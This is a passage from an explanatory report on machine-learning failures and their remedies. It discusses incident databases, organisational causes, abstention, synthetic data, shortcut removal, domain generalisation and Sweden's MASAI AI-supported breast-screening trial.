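The share also depends on where researchers look. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses 22 incidents in one agent system and includes only silent ones. It contrasts them with another study's 156 severe incidents at companies that run language models. Those incidents showed up as outages or slow responses. Better monitoring can also turn a silent failure into a noisy one. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) counts runaway loops and overspent budgets as silent, but a simple spending alert would catch many of them. Every collection also leaves out silent failures that nobody has discovered yet.

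### Organisational causes

Some failures become serious because of what an organisation does with a model's output. In 2014 the BBC exposed cheating in English tests that foreign students took for British visas. The testing company, ETS, then used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas even though it lacked the expertise to check the results and had not yet got an expert opinion on them.

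Experts later put the error rate between 1% and 30%. If that range applies to the roughly 33,900 "invalid" results, between 340 and 10,200 of them were wrong. A better model would have made fewer mistakes, but the Home Office chose to act on results it couldn't assess.

In Idaho, technical and organisational faults reinforced each other. The state built a formula to limit assistance for people with disabilities, but had to discard two-thirds of its records because of errors, leaving thin and doubtful data. People could appeal, but the staff who reviewed appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula's results.

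These cases show that organisational causes matter, but not how common they are. Raji and colleagues focused on failures of the technology and set aside wider problems around it, and the Goals, Methods and Failures labels cover only technical causes. Both methods would therefore undercount organisational causes.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, cite research that attributes AI failures to employees keeping quiet about problems, unclear responsibility and poor documentation. Their own analysis of 9,705 news articles covers how organisations responded to incidents, so it is only indirect evidence about causes. It does show how much a list drawn up in advance can miss, since about 40% of the labels they assigned to those responses described patterns missing from an earlier list based on published frameworks. They had to add whole categories,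 including one for avoidance and denial.

### Why incident records can't give failure rates

Let $N$ be the number of times people use a system, $p$ the chance that it fails each time, and $r$ the share of failures that someone reports. The expected number of recorded incidents is

$$K = N \times p \times r.$$

A database contains only $K$. Suppose two systems have 50 recorded incidents each. People used the first a million times and reported half of its failures, so it failed 100 times, or once in 10,000 uses. They used the second a billion times and reported one failure in 1,000, so it failed 50,000 times, or once in 20,000 uses. The database shows the same count for both, although the second system had 500 times as many failures and half the failure rate.

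Reporting is also selective. Much of the early data in the AI Incident Database came from people at partner organisations. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, from the same database, gives this as a major reason why Google, Facebook and Amazon rank so high in its counts. Li and colleagues point out that because databases record single events, they tend to miss harms that build up slowly.

It is even unclear what counts as one incident. Michigan's fraud-detection system falsely accused people in more than 20,000 cases, which a database could record as one incident or as more than 20,000. Paeth and colleagues describe the same difficulty with chatbots, since a low rate of hallucination can affect thousands of people in much the same way.

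A law requiring companies to report every failure would raise $r$, but we still wouldn't know $N$ unless they also had to report how often people used their systems. Even then, some causes would stay unknown, because companies don't always keep the logs that would explain a failure. The Remote Labor Index could give the share of projects that failed in each way because its researchers set all 240 projects themselves and could count the successes too.

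## What prevents or repairs each failure, and how well?

A developer can use the checks described earlier to find the step where errors enter, and the right repair depends on that step. Every repair also uses resources, usually staff time or labelled examples.

### Limiting or splitting a broad task

A developer can narrow a task by stating an *operating domain* (the conditions under which the system should work) and leaving all other cases to people. Facebook did something like this when it closed M but kept M Suggestions.

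Suppose 700 of a firm's 1,000 monthly invoices have a standard layout. An assistant pays 98% of these correctly but only 60% of the others, so it makes 14 + 120 = 134 errors if it handles them all. The firm then limits it to standard invoices, but the sorting step mistakenly lets through 30 of the other 300. The assistant now makes 14 + 12 = 26 errors, and a clerk pays the other 270 invoices. Almost half of the assistant's remaining errors come from the 30 nonstandard invoices, so the firm should probably improve the sorting next.

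Specifying a narrower task doesn't prevent failures if the system still encounters the excluded cases. Uber designed its self-driving system without allowing for jaywalkers, but people in Tempe still crossed the road outside crosswalks.

A long job can also be split into parts, with each part checked before the next begins. The table assumes 99% reliability per step, independent errors and checks that never miss a fault. The extra work shown doesn't include the checking.

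| How the system does a 100-step job | Jobs that succeed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 37% | None |
| Check at the end, then one repeat of a failed job | 60% | 63% |
| Check after every ten steps, then one repeat of a failed part | 91% | 10% |

If the checks catch only four bad parts in five, the last figure falls to 76%. Someone also has to know what a correct part looks like. That was easy in Epoch AI's pilot experiment, where anyone who glanced at the raw results would have seen GPT-6 Astra's empty runs. It is much harder for an advertisement, which a client may be able to judge only once it is finished.

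### Review by another model or a person

In its tests on freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety used a reviewing agent, or critic, that opened the finished files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief. The Center found the critic especially useful but gave no separate figure for its effect.

The critic probably approved a good deal of work that a client would have rejected, since Claude Fable 5 still failed on 84% of the projects and the Center had set the budgets so that not too many projects would hit the limit. The critic probably had the same trouble with professional software as the Center's over-generous automated judge. The Center adds that OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

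A human reviewer costs more and can fail in other ways. Uber's operator was watching television, and Waymo's remote helper gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus. Human review works best when the reviewer has enough time, can see the evidence and regularly finds something to correct.

### Getting more from thin data

When labels are expensive, developers need to choose carefully which examples to label. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, 280 random payments will include about three frauds. The fraud detector described earlier flagged 280 payments out of 10,000, of which 80 were fraudulent, so labelling the flagged payments finds nearly 30 times as many frauds for the same work. But this leaves out the 20 frauds that the detector missed, which are the ones it most needs to learn from. The developer should therefore label some random payments too, and test only on random ones.

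Synthetic examples cost even less. The simplest are altered copies of real examples, such as photographs with random crops and colour changes. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as removing features, since a model trained on objects in many colours can't rely on colour. Changing the colours helps if colour is misleading, but hurts if the task depends on it, as in picking ripe tomatoes.

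Fully artificial examples do harm when they misrepresent real cases, as IBM's invented cancer patients may have done. They add little when they are too alike, as with the 100,000 pictures of 20 car designs.

A less obvious danger comes from training a model on another model's output. Recall the 10,000 rare kinds of case, about 37% of which were missing from a training set of 100,000 real examples. Suppose a model learns exactly the frequencies in that set and generates 100,000 new examples, which become the only training data for the next model. By chance, some of the surviving kinds won't appear in the new set, and once a kind has gone it can't come back:

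$$q_{t+1} \approx e^{-(1 - q_t)}, \qquad q_0 = 0,$$

where $q_t$ is the share of rare kinds missing from the $t$th training set. The first set is real and misses 37%, the second misses 53%, and the fifth misses 73%. If the developer keeps the original examples in every training set, the figure stays at 37% or below. The harm in this calculation comes from replacing real data, not from adding to it. Synthetic data can still mislead when mixed with real data, for example if it repeats the first model's mistakes so often that they outweigh the real examples.

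Starting from a pretrained model is often the cheapest way to work with few examples, but a firm still has to supply facts the model lacks, such as the firm's product codes.

### Removing a shortcut

A developer can repair a shortcut by changing the training data so that the shortcut no longer works. In the chest X-ray study, giving both hospital systems the same rate of pneumonia had this effect.

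Balancing can discard a lot of data. In the earlier collection of 1,000 photographs, 475 showed sheep on grass, 475 showed neither sheep nor grass, 25 showed sheep without grass, and 25 showed grass without sheep. The largest set with equal numbers from all four groups has only 100 photographs. Giving the 50 exceptions more weight keeps the other photographs in use, but a flexible network may memorise the exceptions.

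Retraining only the last layer is a compromise. A network's earlier layers turn a picture into features, and the last layer weighs those features to reach an answer. If the network can already detect both grass and sheep, the developer can keep the earlier layers and refit the last one on the 100 balanced photographs. Refitting one layer means adjusting far fewer numbers than retraining the whole network, so a small set may be enough.

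The benefit shows up in *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst. Suppose again that the animal clue is right 90% of the time. A network that weights each clue correctly for the original collection will always follow the grass when the two clues disagree.

| Last layer | Average accuracy, original mix | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 95% | 0% |
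| After retraining on balanced groups | 90% | 90% |

These figures follow from the invented numbers and assume that retraining works perfectly. They show why a developer who looks only at the average would reject the repair. The method also requires someone to suspect that the model relies on the grass and to label which photographs contain it, and it can't help if the earlier layers never learned to recognise a sheep.

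Other methods try to remove shortcuts that nobody has identified. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier works best in every training source, on the theory that hospital markings vary from place to place but signs of disease do not. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested it on handwritten digits whose colour was linked to the right answer to a different degree in each source. When they chose the settings using only the training sources, IRM scored 51.8% on the source held out for testing and ordinary training scored 52.0%. When they used labelled examples from the held-out source to choose the settings, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could remove much of the shortcut, but only when the researchers had labels from the new source, which they could also have used for training.

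### Checking inputs and declining to answer

A few kinds of confusing input need only a simple check. Ordinary software can compare an invoice number with a list of paid invoices, which would prevent many double payments without changing the model. Software can also check photographs for blur, though in the Thai clinics this check rejected about a fifth of the photographs.

For other inputs, the system can estimate how likely it is to be right and pass doubtful cases to a person, which is called *abstention*. Suppose an assistant ranks 1,000 invoices by confidence and would get 60 wrong if it paid them all. Having a clerk check an invoice costs \$5, a wrong payment costs \$100, and the clerk makes no mistakes.

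| Invoices the assistant pays | Errors | Error rate on those | Cost of errors and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | \$6,000 |
| 900 | 24 | 2.7% | \$2,900 |
| 800 | 14 | 1.8% | \$2,400 |
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% | \$3,000 |

Passing the least certain tenth to the clerk removes 36 errors. The next tenth removes only 10, but that's still worth \$1,000 for \$500 of checking. After that, the firm pays \$1,500 to avoid nine errors. In general, it should pass an invoice to the clerk when the chance of an error is above

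$$\frac{\text{cost of a check}}{\text{cost of an error}} = \frac{5}{100} = 5\%.$$

All of this depends on the assistant being less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence had nothing to do with its accuracy, the error rate would stay at 6% however many invoices it passed on. Confusing inputs can break the link between confidence and accuracy. In Akimitsu's tests on economics problems, irrelevant passages did the most damage on the problems that models had rated easiest, and a confidence threshold would have let those problems through.

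Many doubtful cases can also arrive at once, as they did for Waymo during the San Francisco power cut, so a firm has to plan for the peak number of cases as well as the average.

### Harder practice and real users

If a robot practises with only one value for friction, its control program can come to depend on that value. *Randomised simulation* varies friction, weight, lighting and other properties between practice runs, so the program has to cope with a range. If the real values fall within that range, the real world is like another practice run. OpenAI's robot hand learned this way and could sometimes solve a real Rubik's Cube without having practised on one.

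The developer still has to know what to vary in the simulation. Varying friction won't prepare a robot hand for a loose sticker, and too wide a range can make the hand move slowly and cautiously in all conditions. Swift's developers instead corrected their simulation with measurements from the real drone.

Testing with simulated users has been less convincing. In the Oxford study of medical chatbots, simulated users did far better than real people, so testing with them alone would have hidden much of the problem.

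The size of such a trial depends mostly on how common the failure is. A developer needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 90% in the share of users who finish a task. A Swedish trial of breast screening needed 100,000 women in total because its main outcome affects about two women in a thousand.

### Keeping up with new places and times

The basic remedy for distribution shift is *local validation*, or testing the system on labelled cases from the place that will use it. The results also help a hospital set its own alarm threshold, since the right threshold for the revised Epic sepsis model varied widely between health systems.

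Testing a system once isn't enough, because conditions change. Monitoring its inputs needs no labels and can give an early warning, but it can't detect when the right answer for the same input changes. Monitoring outcomes can, although it may take a long time. Suppose staff check 100 random cases a week. If the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, they will probably be able to tell within three weeks, but if it doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, they will need about two years.

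Examining why a system fails can speed up its repair. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) describes a method in which a model that reads images and text explains each failure in a robot's video records. Another model then groups the explanations into named types and counts how many fall into each, so that developers can collect more examples of the common types. An automated judge found that 76% of the explanations matched an expert's on simulated kitchen tasks, and 57% did on videos of a real robot. A developer who didn't check the groups could therefore collect data for the wrong problem.

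Retraining on recent local cases can then correct the model, if the model's own effect on those cases hasn't distorted the records. Some researchers have hoped to avoid retraining through *domain generalisation*, which means training a model to work in new places from the start. They train it on several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and test it on a source that wasn't in the training data.

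Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled data, with eight methods designed to help models work on data from sources not used in training. They used seven collections of images, gave every method the same network designs and the same number of attempts at finding good settings, and trained 45,900 networks. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen sources. The best of the eight methods, which makes the features from different sources statistically similar, averaged 67.2%, and the worst averaged 65.5%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, whichever way the researchers chose the settings.

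Earlier papers had reported larger gains, probably in part because they compared new methods with weak versions of ordinary training. With a larger network, altered copies of the images and careful tuning, ordinary training beat the best published results on all four collections that the researchers compared. On wildlife-camera photographs, however, one special method scored about two points higher than ordinary training, although the margin of error was nearly as large.

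Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks using ordinary methods and eight special ones, and concluded that the special methods improved results only marginally. The third column below averages their results for the eight special methods.

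| Task | Ordinary training | Average special method | Best special method | Trained on the new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens | 63.0% | 66.1% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons | 67.9% | 70.1% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 73.2% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative opinions | 65.6% | 64.3% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

"Marginal" seems too harsh for the first three rows, and an 8-point gain on motor faults could be valuable. But it is hard to know which method to use. The one that did best on kitchen actions with video and sound came last on motor faults, behind ordinary training. Examples from the new source helped far more than any method in every row except the first. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly point out that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to collect and label a few.

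The larger change since 2020 has been to start from a large pretrained model. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of models that label every part of an image, describes a shift away from extracting general features from the developer's own data. Newer methods try to preserve what the pretrained model has already learned while adapting it to the task.

Pretrained models may do well on a supposedly new source partly because their training data already included it. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) tested this with CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text from the web. Retraining CLIP without certain kinds of picture would have been too expensive, so the researchers made it forget them with an unlearning procedure. Methods that rely on the pretrained weights then showed weaknesses. Unlearning only approximates a model that was never trained on the pictures,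 and it may also damage other knowledge. Still, a hospital with an unusual scanner shouldn't assume that a model's success on web photographs will carry over to its scans.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every woman's X-rays. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce that work without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

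The software, Transpara, gave each examination in the second group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10. They could see the score and, after reading the images themselves, could switch on marks highlighting suspicious areas. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so that the best readers wouldn't all read the same group.

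The trial's main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
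| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. This is strong evidence because the researchers randomly assigned women to each kind of reading and followed them for two years.

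The trial didn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, though some reports suggest it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says that AI support reduced them by 12%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did establish that AI support was not much worse, because 18% is below the 20% increase the researchers had decided beforehand to accept.

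It is also unclear how many of the extra cancers were worth finding early. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, so most of the extra ones would probably have been found at the next screening, later or never. Finding a dangerous cancer two years early could save a life, but finding a harmless one leads to needless treatment. The software didn't increase detection of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. Later screening rounds should help make this clearer.

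MASAI avoided or limited each of the four kinds of failure. The task was narrow, because the software checked standard X-ray views for one disease and left the decision to a radiologist. Thin data was less of a risk than in most medical projects because, according to ecancer, the developers had trained and tested the software on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries.

Confusing inputs had a safe fallback in standard double reading, which handled the 342 examinations that a software fault left without an analysis. The radiologists also often overruled the software. They were told to call back women in the highest-risk 1% or so unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 39% of these women.

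The trial addressed the problem of simplified testing by having radiologists use the software on the women who came for screening, and by checking the results against biopsies and cancer records. A test of the software alone on old images could not have shown whether radiologists would ignore correct warnings or follow wrong ones.

The trial doesn't show how well the system would work elsewhere, because it used one make of X-ray machine, in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists. If the system relied on a shortcut specific to that machine, the trial wouldn't have revealed it. The researchers had no data on ethnicity, so they couldn't compare groups, although up to 35% of the women eligible for screening had an immigrant background. One type of tumour, invasive lobular cancer, was found 31 times with AI support and 40 times without. That difference could easily be chance, but a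 good average can hide worse results for particular types of tumour.

The results also apply to only one version of the software, and Kristina Lång, who led the trial, has called for continuous monitoring wherever screening programmes adopt such tools. A much larger trial has begun in the UK. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, it will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years and test whether, with AI support, most images need only one specialist instead of two.
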